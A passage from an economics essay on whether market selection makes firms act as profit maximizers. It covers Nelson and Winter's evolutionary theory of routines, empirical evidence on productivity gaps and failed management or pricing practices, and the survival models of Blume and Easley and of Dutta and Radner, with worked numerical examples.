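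The period over which we measure profit also matters. Suppose one firm neglects maintenance and makes $3 million a year for two years and $1 million a year after that, while a careful rival makes $2 million every year. After three years the first firm has earned $7 million and the rival $6 million. After ten years the totals are $14 million and $20 million. If a crisis at the end of the third year bankrupts every firm with less than $6.5 million saved, only the negligent firm survives. It maximized profit over three years, but an economist who inferred from its survival that it was maximizing profit over ten years would be wrong.

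### Is a rough tendency enough?

Defenders of the standard theory can accept most of this and reply that they need much less than full maximization. Economists mainly use the theory to predict the direction of change. In his 1967 talk, Winter gave the textbook prediction that a firm will buy less of an input and make less of its product if the input becomes more expensive relative to the product. Defenders can say that predictions like this hold as long as profitable firms tend to grow and unprofitable ones tend to shrink. Alchian used his example of rising wages to defend the theory in much this way.

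We can test the reply on the three plants. When the price rises from $20 to $24, standard theory predicts that each plant will make 20 percent more. If the three rules are equally common, total output at first rises by only about 1 percent, because the plants that aim for $200 in revenue cut back. If half the plants follow the revenue rule and a quarter follow each of the others, output at first falls by about 3 percent, so even the predicted direction is wrong.

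Over a longer period, the defenders do better. All three rules make money at $24, so firms open new plants until the price returns to $20, and by then the industry is producing more than it did before demand rose. This happens whatever mix of rules the firms follow, provided they reinvest their profits or newcomers enter. Given enough time, the reply is sound for changes that work through growth and entry, but it is weak for the first months after a change and doesn't help a government that needs to know how large an effect will be. Selection doesn't always give the right direction even in the long run, since in Alchian's wage case the outcome depended on which firms had lower costs to begin with.

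Correctly predicting the direction of a change also provides little evidence that firms maximize. Winter calls this the "bills on the sidewalk problem" in his 2016 essay. A mainstream economist challenges a critic to find hundred-dollar bills lying on the street. There are none, but the critic's theory also predicts that someone will have picked them up. Winter says the same applies to the prediction that demand curves slope down, and that economists wrongly count such shared successes as evidence for the orthodox theory.

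He compares profit maximization to an engineering approximation, which can work well in one setting and badly in another. He thinks we could use a good theory of the firm to determine "when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption and when not". For the three plants, the assumption is reasonable for predicting industry output once firms have had time to build, but poor for predicting output next month.

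## Routines: what is selected in Nelson and Winter's theory

Winter's distinction between actions and rules did not explain why a firm would keep the same rule from year to year. He worked out an answer with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms want profit but do not maximize it. They follow routines, which are regular and fairly stable ways of doing things, such as a pricing rule or a production method. Firms search for better routines, and they grow or shrink according to their results.

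Both men also distrusted the "production function", the standard theory's summary of every known way to turn inputs into output. Winter recalled in 2016 that he and Nelson thought economists kept using it because they assumed firms optimize, and an optimizer needs a clear set of options to choose from.

### Why firms keep their routines

The textbook firm can, in effect, look up any production method in a public file at no cost. In *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes*, Winter (1983) objected that such a file would remove the main incentive to innovate. In Nelson and Winter's theory, a firm stores its knowledge in its routines and maintains it by using it, much as people maintain their skills. A bakery that stopped making croissants ten years ago may still own the recipe and the ovens, but it probably can't make good croissants tomorrow.

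Much of this knowledge is tacit: people can do the job but cannot fully explain how. This helps supply the retention missing from Alchian's account, because a firm cannot easily swap one set of working habits for another. It also slows imitation, since a rival cannot learn the work just by reading instructions.

Routines include ways of thinking as well as ways of making things. A firm that calculates its most profitable output every month is therefore following a routine, and it competes with firms that follow cruder ones.

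Firms change their routines by searching, and in several of the models poor results trigger the search. A firm may look for methods close to its own or try to copy a rival. It may also get ideas from outside the industry or from its own staff. Winter suggests that a small firm might look in its suggestion box. Outside ideas usually arrive in fragments, such as a customer's complaint or a better lubricant for a machine, and the firm has to fit them into a routine whose parts already depend on one another.

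### One year in a model industry

Nelson and Winter used computer simulations to study how such an industry develops. In a small example with invented numbers, three firms own 100 machines each. Each machine costs $16,000 a year to run, including wages, replacement and a normal return to the owners. Customers spend $4.8 million a year on the product whatever its price.

| Firm | Tons per machine | Output in tons | Profit | Machines next year |
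|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12,000 | $320,000 | 110 |
| B | 100 | 10,000 | $0 | 100 |
| C | 80 | 8,000 | −$320,000 | 90 |

Each firm runs all its machines, so the industry makes 30,000 tons, which sell for $160 a ton. One of A's machines brings in $19,200 and one of C's only $12,800. A new machine costs $32,000, so A can buy ten with its profit, while C cannot afford to replace ten that wear out.

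C also searches, because it is losing money. If it finds nothing, the industry makes 30,400 tons the next year and the price falls to about $158. B has changed nothing, but it now loses about $21,000 and has to search as well. If C instead copies A's method, output rises to 34,000 tons and the price falls to about $141. A's profit drops by two-thirds, to about $104,000.

Winter divides such changes into selection, which is the effect of firms growing at different rates with their routines held constant, and search, which is everything else. If C copies A, average output per machine rises from 100 tons to 113.3, with selection accounting for 1.3 tons and search for the other 12. The proportions depend on the invented numbers, but Nelson (2017), in *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, reports that most empirical studies also find that better practices spread mainly because more firms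 adopt them. This weakens the claim that competition produces efficient firms whatever their managers intend, because an imitator has to notice that a rival is doing better and work out why.

The real simulations also include chance, since a firm that pays for research may find nothing. Nelson and Winter found that even an industry of many equal-sized firms tends to become concentrated, because productive firms earn more and their success makes further success more likely. Some runs started with sixteen identical firms, so the eventual leaders in those runs owed their size to luckier searches rather than better initial routines. Concentration tended to be lower when firms put their effort into imitating rather than innovating, and higher when technology advanced quickly.

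### When the ranking of routines changes

Nelson and Winter also analyzed selection equilibrium, as Winter had in his earlier model. Suppose nobody in the example finds a method better than A's. A's method then spreads until the price reaches $133.33, where A's method breaks even and the other two lose money. The industry ends up with 300 machines, all using A's method, and its firms behave as if they had chosen the most profitable known method.

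This result depends on A's method being the most profitable at every price. If it isn't, the problem that Nelson and Winter acknowledged arises.

Suppose method X takes 3 hours of labor and $10 worth of machine time per unit, while method Y takes 1 hour and $30 worth. At a wage of $8 an hour, X costs $34 and Y costs $38, so firms using X grow faster. But X needs more labor, so the local wage rises as X spreads, and would reach $14 if every firm used it. At that wage, X costs $52 and Y only $44. The two methods cost the same at a wage of $10. If the wage rises linearly from $8 to $14 with X's share of output, it reaches $10 when that share is one-third. X's share grows when it is below one-third and shrinks when it is above, so selection preserves both methods.

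An economist who ranked the methods at the initial wage would have predicted that X would take over completely. The mixture is still consistent with profit maximization, since neither type of firm could cut its costs by switching methods. However, a firm's growth can also change the prices that other industries face, and those industries may then affect the firm's own. Blume and Easley point out that Nelson and Winter raised this problem but did not analyze a whole economy in which it occurs.

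An industry may also never reach selection equilibrium because the best available method keeps improving. Winter describes a "science-based" regime, in which firms turn ideas from universities and government laboratories into working methods. If the industry spends a constant amount on research, its productivity tends to trail the advancing opportunities by a distance that depends on how much it spends.

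### How an industry responds to higher wages

Standard theory predicts that when wages rise, firms will use fewer workers per machine. Nelson and Winter split the industry's response into three parts: firms applying their existing rules to the new wage, some firms growing while others shrink, and firms finding new rules. We can write the split as an identity. Let s<sub>i</sub> be firm i's share of the industry's machines and r<sub>i</sub> its number of workers per machine, both before the wage rise. Let r̂<sub>i</sub> be the number its old rule prescribes at the new wage, and let primes mark the values after firms have grown and searched. The change in the industry's average is then

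$$\Delta R = \sum_i s_i(\hat r_i-r_i)+\sum_i (s_i'-s_i)\hat r_i+\sum_i s_i'(r_i'-\hat r_i)$$

Suppose two firms start with equal numbers of machines, one employing 1 worker per machine and the other 3. The second firm has a rule that limits its payroll, so when wages rise, it cuts back to 2.8 workers per machine.

| Stage | First firm's share of machines | Workers per machine in the two firms | Industry average |
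|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 50% | 1 and 3 | 2.00 |
| Existing rules respond | 50% | 1 and 2.8 | 1.90 |
| The first firm grows relative to the second | 60% | 1 and 2.8 | 1.72 |
| The second firm finds a new method | 60% | 1 and 2 | 1.40 |

Alchian's wage example contained only the second of these changes. Firms following their existing rules may also respond in the wrong direction. For example, the plants aiming for a fixed revenue cut output when the price rises.

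Search can move the industry in the predicted direction even if firms find new methods at random. Suppose a firm uses 10 hours of labor and 10 hours of machine time per unit, each costing $10 an hour. It is equally likely to discover a method that uses 8 hours of labor and 11.8 of machine time, or one that uses 11.8 hours of labor and 8 of machine time. Either would cut its unit cost from $200 to $198, so it would adopt whichever it found. If the wage rises to $12, the current method costs $220, the labor-saving one $214 and the labor-using one $221.60. The firm now adopts only the labor-saving method. It only has to compare each discovery with its current method, which is much easier than finding the best method overall.

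In *Factor Price Changes and Factor Substitution in an Evolutionary Model*, Nelson and Winter (1975) derived essentially the textbook conclusion about input prices without assuming that firms maximize or that the industry is in equilibrium. This gives economists a reason to trust the conclusion even if they doubt that firms maximize.

The theory is also consistent with the answers to Lester's questionnaires. If firms search harder when their results get worse, higher wages should lead managers to look for better methods, and most of the managers he questioned said they did.

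### Is this natural selection?

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes. Unlike organisms, though, successful firms in their theory usually grow instead of having offspring, and they deliberately look for improvements. Nelson and Winter's account of search combines Darwinian selection with a "Lamarckian" element, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

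Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, defend the comparison by separating what gets copied from what faces competition. They treat habits and routines as replicators, the things that get copied, and firms as "interactors", entities whose dealings with their environment determine what happens to the replicators they carry. In their account, a firm's success affects how common its routines become, just as an animal's success affects how common its genes become.

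They adopt a fairly strict test of copying, which the anthropologist Robert Aunger proposed. The original must help cause the copy, the two must be alike in relevant respects, the information that makes them alike must come from the original, and one thing must become two. Habits meet these conditions indirectly, through behavior. An apprentice watches a baker knead dough, imitates the movements and eventually acquires a similar habit, even if the two people's brains differ in detail. If the baker has improvised an improvement, the apprentice may pick that up too, so people can pass on what they have learned.

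The test fits imitation between firms well, because if C copies A's method, two firms have it instead of one. It fits growth less well. When A opens a second factory and trains new staff, it arguably makes a new copy of its routine, but this is less clear when it adds a night shift at the old factory. The effect on A's market share may be the same in both cases.

However, selection among firms doesn't seem to need reproduction. Organisms die, so a trait can become more common over generations only if offspring resemble their parents. A firm can last for a century and grow a hundredfold, and if it keeps using the same routine, that routine becomes more common as the firm grows, even if no other firm inherits it.

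Selection can also operate when firms search purposefully, but it explains less the better managers can predict which innovations will work. Nelson observes that new things almost always turn out differently from what their inventors had in mind. Competition still has many failures to eliminate if half of all carefully planned innovations fail. If managers could reliably tell which innovations would work, their foresight would explain most of the outcome.

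Search also does some of the selecting. A bad method becomes less common when firms that use it shrink and when firms switch to a better one. Winter's division between selection and search is useful for measuring these effects, but both can favor more profitable methods.

Customers and creditors reward or punish the firm as a whole, not each of its routines. Suppose one routine saves a firm $5 per unit and another wastes $1. If its rivals have neither routine, the firm grows and the wasteful routine spreads with it. Manne and Zywicki overlook this possibility when they argue that persistent bureaucracy in profitable firms is probably efficient. The bureaucracy may have survived because the firm has a good product.

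A firm can separate its good routines from its bad ones only if it can tell which produced the profit. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) calls the firm a "credit assignment mechanism" for this reason. Market profits and losses go to the firm, and the people inside it generally receive rewards only through its accounts and incentive schemes. If a company pays its sales staff by the number of contracts they sign, staff who offer ruinous discounts may earn the largest bonuses, and others will copy them. Selection inside the firm then favors a routine for which the market would penalize the firm.

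In his 2016 essay, Winter wrote that recent controversies had shown how much remained to be learned about how individuals, firms and markets interact. He also acknowledged that the theory had influenced research on business strategy, technology and organizations more than it had influenced economics. He thought this made sense because an evolutionary approach requires researchers to study how businesses work, while mainstream economists treat a firm's internal processes as details they can ignore.

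## How strong selection is among real firms

Nelson and Winter's theory does not determine how strong selection is in any actual industry. If selection were strong, plants that make the same product should be about equally efficient, because the worst would soon close and the best would take over their customers. Economists can test this prediction with census and company records covering thousands of businesses.

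### How far apart plants are

The usual measure of productivity is total factor productivity, a plant's output divided by an index of its labor, capital and materials. Syverson (2010) surveyed the research in *What Determines Productivity?*. Within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the average ratio is over 5.

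The American data are old, since Syverson (2004) used the 1977 Census of Manufactures. That paper also found that value added per worker was nearly twice as high at the 75th percentile plant as at the 25th. This measure exaggerates differences in efficiency, though, because some plants have more machines per worker.

A productivity ratio of 1.92 between plants is hard to reconcile with strong selection. If the better plant makes a unit for $10, the worse one spends $19.20. If both sell the same product at the same price and the worse plant covers its costs, the better one earns at least $9.20 a unit and has a strong incentive to expand until the other closes.

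Some of the gap probably reflects what the census fails to record rather than differences in efficiency. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes the effect of anything unrecorded that raises output. A plant with unusually skilled workers looks efficient if the census counts only their hours. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, added workers' schooling, experience and pay to the calculation, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles narrowed.

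Selection also needs the better plants to stay better. According to Syverson, a plant keeps on average 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead from one year to the next. He reasonably calls such differences persistent, but they may not persist for long enough. Suppose a firm's lead in growth starts at s and shrinks with its lead in productivity, so that a fraction ρ remains after each year. Its total gain on its rivals is then

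$$s + \rho s + \rho^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

If s is 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.8, the total is 50 points. The firm's market share relative to everyone else's rises by about 65 percent and then stops rising, so a firm that began with 1 percent of the market ends with about 1.6 percent. With a constant lead of 10 points, it would reach half the market in 46 years. This calculation probably understates the strength of selection, because errors in the records make productivity look less stable than it is, and some plants may have permanent advantages that a single average hides.

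### Which plants close

Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive than less efficient competitors in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Selection therefore does occur, but it is less clear what the market selects for.

Most business data record what a plant earned rather than how many units it made. A plant can therefore look productive because it charges high prices. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking:

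| | Units made from $1,000 of inputs | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 120 | $9 | $1,080 | $80 |
| Plant B | 100 | $11 | $1,100 | $100 |

Plant A is 20 percent more efficient, but B brings in more revenue from the same inputs and makes more profit. If one of them has to close, it may well be A.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that made more from their inputs tended to charge less. Earlier studies had used revenue, which mixed the effects of efficiency and demand on survival. Those effects worked in opposite directions in the data, so the studies understated both. Better measurement therefore strengthens the case that efficient plants last longer. But it also shows that efficiency is only part of what keeps a plant open,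 since survival depends on profit, which can also come from a good location or loyal customers.

New plants in these industries were at least as efficient as old ones and usually charged less, but they were much smaller, most likely because they had not yet won many customers. An efficient new plant may therefore need years to take business from an established plant that has no cost advantage.

### Whether better firms grow faster

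Exit removes bad firms, but good practices spread by selection only if the firms that have them also grow. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, tested this on manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They first divided each industry's productivity growth, much as Winter had, into improvement within firms and the movement of market share between them. Improvement within firms, driven by the larger ones, accounted for more of the growth.

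They then looked at whether productive firms grew faster. The relationship was weak in all four countries, though selection had more effect on small and medium-sized firms. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) found a similar result in large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms earned higher profits year after year, but efficiency and profitability were only weakly related to growth. These weak relationships are a problem for applying the replicator equation to firms.

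A defender of selection could answer that each firm has a best size that depends on its productivity. An excellent baker might open three shops and stop there because she can't supervise a fourth. Productive firms would then be large, but only firms whose productivity had recently improved would be growing. Dosi and colleagues do find that changes in relative efficiency affect growth more than its level does, but the overall relationship between efficiency and growth is still weak. The defense also weakens the case for selection considerably, because if the best baker stops at three shops, mediocre bakers can keep the rest of the town's customers indefinitely.

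Competition thus seems better at closing the worst firms than at expanding the best. This is roughly what we would expect from Alchian's standard of viability, but it is much weaker selection than Friedman claimed.

Selection can also weaken over time. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, examined why job reallocation, the movement of jobs from shrinking to growing businesses, had declined in every sector of the US economy since 2000. They found that a given productivity advantage led to less employment growth than it had before, especially at young businesses. Productivity gaps within industries had widened, so the decline could not be explained by businesses becoming more alike.

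### Badly managed textile mills in India

These studies show that unproductive firms survive, but they don't show that the managers are making mistakes. A plant might use old methods because better ones would not be profitable in its circumstances. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested this possibility with a field experiment on large Indian textile firms.

The researchers gave free consulting to a randomly chosen group of plants and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 20 plants at 17 firms, and 14 of the plants received the full treatment. The consultants promoted 38 practices that had long been standard in richer countries, such as recording defects, keeping track of yarn and servicing machines before they broke down. At the start, the plants used only about a quarter of these practices. Adopting them raised productivity by 17 percent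 in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

The changes cost a firm less than $3,000. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at full price, and a preliminary estimate put the gain in annual profit at around $228,000, so even a firm that paid full price would have recovered its money in a little over a year. The owners had not adopted about 15 percent of the practices because they had never heard of them, and another 45 percent because they wrongly believed the practices would be unprofitable. Some argued that their quality was so good that they did not need to record defects, though it was poor by international standards.

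Many of these firms had been in business for 20 years or more, so competition had not corrected the mistake by closing them. In a policy brief on the experiment, the IGC, a research center on growth in developing countries, blames limits on the growth of the better firms (IGC 2011). Every senior manager in the sample belonged to the family that owned the firm. When the researchers asked the owner of one of the best-managed firms why he didn't expand, he answered "no sons, no brothers". The number of people a firm employed correlated much more strongly with how many brothers and sons a leading director had (0.69) than with the quality of its management (0.22). New firms also struggled to find finance, and a 50 percent tariff kept out foreign cloth.

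So success in this industry depended largely on the size of the owner's family. Seventeen firms are a small sample, though, and the worst of them might not have survived in a market open to Chinese imports.

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants were still much better managed than the control plants, but they had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm. Few had spread to other firms, although Alchian argued that successful practices become common through imitation.

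Losing half of the practices in nine years is a rate of about 7.7 percent a year. At that rate, in the earlier model of imperfect retention, badly managed firms would keep 77 percent of the market (7.7 divided by 10) even if well-managed firms grew 10 percentage points a year faster. Practices that a firm develops itself may last longer than those that outside consultants bring in, so the true share could be much lower.

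### Uniform prices in American stores

Large American retailers have decades of experience, detailed sales data and plenty of competition, so their mistakes are harder to excuse. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) examined the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores and found that most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores. They found the same pattern in drugstores and mass merchandise stores.

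Within the average food chain, income per person ranged from $23,100 around a store at the 10th percentile to $41,600 around one at the 90th, and poorer customers were more sensitive to prices. A 1 percent price increase reduced sales by about 2.2 percent at the less price-sensitive end of a typical chain and by about 2.8 percent at the other end. By the markup formula that Mongin cites, the best price is 1.82 times marginal cost in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, a difference of 17 percent, but actual prices differed by 0.4 percent.

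By this estimate, the median food chain could earn $16.1 million more a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, if it set the best price in each store. For a chain at the 90th percentile, the figure is $91.6 million.

The estimate depends on how customers respond to prices, and weekly sales data might not show how they would respond to a lasting price change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked this with 114 stores that changed hands in eight acquisitions and promptly switched to their new owners' prices. Customers responded less strongly to these lasting changes than the weekly data would predict, but largely the same stores had the most price-sensitive customers by both measures. Using quarterly instead of weekly responses makes the estimated loss somewhat smaller.

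Uniform prices might also raise profits in ways the estimate misses. Customers could resent paying more than people in another town, or a chain that commits to one price everywhere might avoid local price wars. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt the first explanation, since few shoppers in Akron know what a store in Milwaukee charges. They could not rule out the second, but chains that faced more local competition did not price more uniformly. They suspect that the main cause is inertia among managers. Chains with more money at stake did vary their prices more, as we would expect if changing the system takes a fixed amount of effort or money. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that uniformity also varies among products within the same food category.

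The chains were much better at setting their overall price level. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that, across chains, average prices rose with customers' willingness to pay by 83 percent of the amount the model predicts, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full amount. Within chains, the figure was 9 percent. Selection could explain this pattern, since a chain that charged far too much for its typical customer would lose business. But managers who thought carefully only about their typical customer would produce the same pattern.

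If the lost profit is real, competition allows it partly because a chain that forgoes $16 million can still pay its suppliers and staff. Its rivals mostly forgo similar sums, so it isn't at a disadvantage. A chain that priced flexibly would also take a long time to displace the others. Suppose it reinvested the whole gain of 1.6 percent of revenue and needed to invest 50 cents for each additional dollar of annual sales. It would grow 3.2 percentage points a year faster than its rivals and would take about 140 years to go from 1 percent of the market to half.

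Rivals could copy it much sooner than that if they noticed. But a former executive of a large national retailer told the researchers that, of the many opportunities retailers miss, "this may be one of the smaller ones". If so, a chain with the wrong price in almost every store can still beat one that prices perfectly, as long as it makes fewer of the bigger mistakes.

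## Do profit-maximizing firms outlast the others?

Retail chains with the wrong prices may survive only because selection has not had enough time to eliminate them. Theorists have studied what happens when selection has unlimited time, and two of their results seem to conflict. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to go bankrupt, and that after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be ones that don't maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2002) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, profit-maximizing firms drive out the others.

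### When the higher return wins

In Blume and Easley's first model, nobody can borrow or buy shares. Each firm has one owner, who collects the year's revenue, consumes part of it and spends the rest on inputs for next year's output. Nothing happens by chance, and owners foresee prices correctly. A maximizing firm gets the most revenue it can from its input budget, while other firms follow worse rules.

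Let u<sub>t</sub> be the benefit an owner would get from spending one more dollar on herself in year t. Let R<sub>t</sub> be the revenue that the last dollar invested brings in a year later, and β her discount factor, which is the weight she gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. If she has planned well, she can't gain by moving a dollar from one use to the other, so

$$u_t = \beta R_t\,u_{t+1}$$

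Write this for two owners, h and k, and divide one equation by the other:

$$\frac{u^h_{t+1}}{u^k_{t+1}} = \frac{\beta_k R^k_t}{\beta_h R^h_t}\cdot\frac{u^h_t}{u^k_t}$$

Suppose k's discounted return βR is persistently lower than h's, so that the first fraction on the right, multiplied over all the years, goes to zero. Then the ratio on the left also goes to zero. Its numerator cannot go to zero, because h can never consume more than the whole economy produces and another dollar would always be worth something to her. The denominator must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if k's consumption goes to zero. Her share of the capital also goes to zero, since otherwise she could consume more of it and be better off.

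If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns the higher return drives out the other, even if the firms are in different industries. But in Blume and Easley's examples, more patient owners reinvest a larger fraction of their revenue, so a less efficient firm can outgrow a more efficient one if its owner is patient enough.

A firm that is the only producer of a good also survives, however badly its owner runs it. As it shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm earns enough to stay in business.

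### Survivors that still waste resources

If all owners are equally patient and every technology has at least one maximizing firm, only maximizers survive. But Blume and Easley show that even then, the economy may never reach the efficient outcome that standard theory predicts.

In their example, one firm makes mostly one good, which we can call sausages, and a second firm makes mostly another, which we can call buns. If the sausage firm has too much capital, it makes too many sausages, and because people want sausages and buns in nearly fixed proportions, the price of sausages collapses. The firm loses money and shrinks. The next year sausages are scarce and buns plentiful, so the sausage firm makes a large profit and grows too big again. Its owner can see the bad year coming but has nowhere else to invest.

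These swings persist if customers don't readily substitute one good for the other, so that a 10 percent rise in the price of sausages relative to buns reduces the ratio of sausages to buns they buy by less than about 4 percent. If the reduction is 3.3 percent, the sausage firm's share of all capital in Blume and Easley's equations alternates between 36 and 79 percent, while the efficient share is 54 percent. Customers are then as badly off as if they lost 15 percent of the efficient output of both goods one year and 27 percent the next.

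With more than two firms, the swings can even eliminate the efficient ones:

| Firm | Sausages per unit of input | Buns per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. If firm 1 had 26 percent of the inputs and firm 2 the rest, together they would make as many sausages per unit of input as firm 4 and 9 percent more buns. Yet when customers are very unwilling to substitute sausages for buns or buns for sausages, only firms 3 and 4 survive. Firms 1 and 2 are more specialized, so their returns vary more when prices change, and large swings in returns slow a firm's growth. A firm that gains 60 percent one year and loses 50 percent the next averages a 5 percent return but ends up with 80 percent of its original capital.

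Blume and Easley also let an entrepreneur with firm 1's technology enter a market that contains only firms 3 and 4. In their simulations, the newcomer loses everything, even when starting with a third of all the capital. But if firms 1 and 2 merged, a single owner could divide capital correctly between them and would drive out firms 3 and 4.

These examples depend on customers who barely substitute one good for another and on owners who can invest only in their own firms. A trader who could store sausages from one year to the next would make money and dampen the swings. Beker (2008), in *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium*, analyzes another industry in which firms grow from retained earnings. Competition there eventually brings profits down to zero, as standard theory predicts. Blume and Easley's examples therefore show that selection can fail to produce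 an efficient economy, but they give little idea of how often it does.

### Investors who back the wrong firms

In a capital market, investors can move their money to the firms they expect to do best. If they all forecast correctly, they never fund a non-maximizing firm, so the economy is efficient from the start and there are no such firms for selection to remove. Non-maximizing firms can operate only if some investors make mistakes, and they can last only if those investors keep their wealth.

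Blume and Easley construct a case with two investors. One always expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. The other always puts 87.5 percent of his savings into technology 1 and the rest into technology 3, which makes only 80 percent as much as technology 2 from the same inputs. The first investor takes over the market only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of all wealth.

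The first investor expects technologies 1 and 2 to pay the same, so he doesn't care how he divides his money between them. Blume and Easley give him a rule under which he puts much less into technology 1 when he doesn't own all the wealth. With 90 percent of the wealth, he puts only 24 percent of his money there. Technology 1 then receives 30 percent of all capital instead of the 53 percent it should, and its output becomes scarce and expensive. The second investor has most of his money in technology 1 and earns more overall, despite the waste.

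This result relies heavily on an invented rule, and Blume and Easley acknowledge that under other rules the first investor always wins. He would also win under this rule if he could correctly forecast whatever the other investor did, but they consider that too much to expect. For example, if the other investor moved all his money to a different firm every thirteenth year, the first would have to anticipate each move and offset it exactly.

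Beker (2004), in *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?*, similarly concluded that entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out those with efficient ones, other things being equal, when people cannot insure against or bet on everything that might happen.

### Why a profit maximizer goes bankrupt

Blume and Easley left out luck, which is central to Dutta and Radner's model. In that model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random around a positive average. Earnings add to the firm's capital, the owner withdraws money when she likes, and the firm goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero.

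Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the market interest rate. They considered using earnings instead, but because each withdrawal brings bankruptcy closer, an owner who maximized expected earnings would never take any money out, and her investors would receive nothing.

An extra dollar in the firm helps protect it from bankruptcy, which is worth a lot when the firm has little capital and less as capital accumulates. At some level of capital b, a dollar inside the firm is worth the same as a dollar outside. The maximizing owner withdraws nothing until capital reaches b, then immediately withdraws any excess. If she can also choose among projects, she picks the ones with the least risk relative to their average earnings when the firm is close to failing, and the ones with the highest average earnings when its capital is at b.

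A firm that follows this policy is certain to fail eventually. Its capital never exceeds b, so there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it all up, and the firm faces that risk again and again.

"Eventually" can be a long time. If yearly earnings have mean μ and variance v, and the firm starts with capital y no greater than b, Dutta and Radner's formula for its expected life is

$$T(y) = \frac{v}{2\mu^2}\,e^{2\mu b/v}\left(1-e^{-2\mu y/v}\right)-\frac{y}{\mu}$$

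The table applies it to firms that start with $2 million, when the standard deviation of yearly earnings is $2 million and the interest rate is 5 percent:

| Average yearly earnings | Capital above which the owner withdraws everything | Chance of failing before the first dividend | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $7.2 million | 53% | 15 years |
| $1 million | $8.4 million | 36% | 81 years |
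| $2 million | $7.1 million | 13% | 540 years |

A risky business with thin earnings is certain to fail, and soon enough for that to matter in practice. The most profitable firm in the table will probably outlast its market.

### Firms that can last forever

Now suppose that the owner withdraws money at a steady rate below the firm's average earnings. The firm's capital then grows on average by some amount m a year, with variance v. Let p(y) be the probability that a firm with capital y never fails. Over a very short time dt, the capital changes by a random amount with mean m dt and variance v dt. The chance of survival today must equal the average of the chances the firm could have a moment later, so

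$$p(y) = p(y) + m\,p'(y)\,dt + \frac{v}{2}\,p''(y)\,dt$$

This simplifies to

$$\frac{v}{2}\,p''(y) + m\,p'(y) = 0$$

The slope p′ must therefore shrink exponentially at the rate 2m/v. A firm with no capital has already failed, so p(0) = 0, and a firm with unlimited capital is safe, so p approaches 1 as y grows. The only solution that fits is

$$p(y) = 1 - e^{-2my/v}$$

If m is 1, y is 2 and v is 4, the probability is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63 percent. These values would describe the last firm in the table if its owner withdrew $1 million a year from average earnings of $2 million. The firm's capital tends to grow without limit, so if it survives the dangerous early years, it may never come close to failing again.

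But paying a steady dividend from the first day is a poor way to survive. The steady payer has a 37 percent chance of failing, mostly while it is young, whereas the maximizer has only a 13 percent chance of failing before it pays anything. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the maximizer becomes the more likely of the two to have failed only after about 200 years. The steady payer's dividends are also worth less, with a present value of about $13 million compared with $31 million for the maximizer's.

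A more cautious owner can do better by copying the maximizer but leaving part of each dividend in the firm. Her firm then always has at least as much capital as the maximizer's, so it cannot fail first. If she later starts withdrawing less than the firm earns on average, it has a chance of lasting forever.

Investors may be willing to fund such a firm even though it earns them less than it could. Suppose a project could return $1.30 in present value for each dollar invested, and investors require only $1.10. The owner can then give investors 85 percent of every dividend that a maximizer would pay, which is worth just over $1.10 per dollar invested, and keep the other 15 percent in the firm. Dutta and Radner show that some projects will be able to return more than investors require if few firms can match the best one, or if all of a firm's starting capital remains available to it as cash.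 If anyone could instantly copy the best firm, competition for funds would eliminate this excess return, and investors would fund only maximizers.

Owners must also want to be this cautious. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people would choose such caution by having them play a version of the model on a computer. Each player's cash balance rose or fell at random five times a second, rising slightly more often. Players set a ceiling on the balance and withdrew any cash above it. The round ended at a random moment and any cash left in the account disappeared, so players were paid only for what they had withdrawn. When the most profitable ceiling also gave good odds of survival, players moved decisively toward it. When it made bankruptcy likely, they kept setting their ceilings above the most profitable level.

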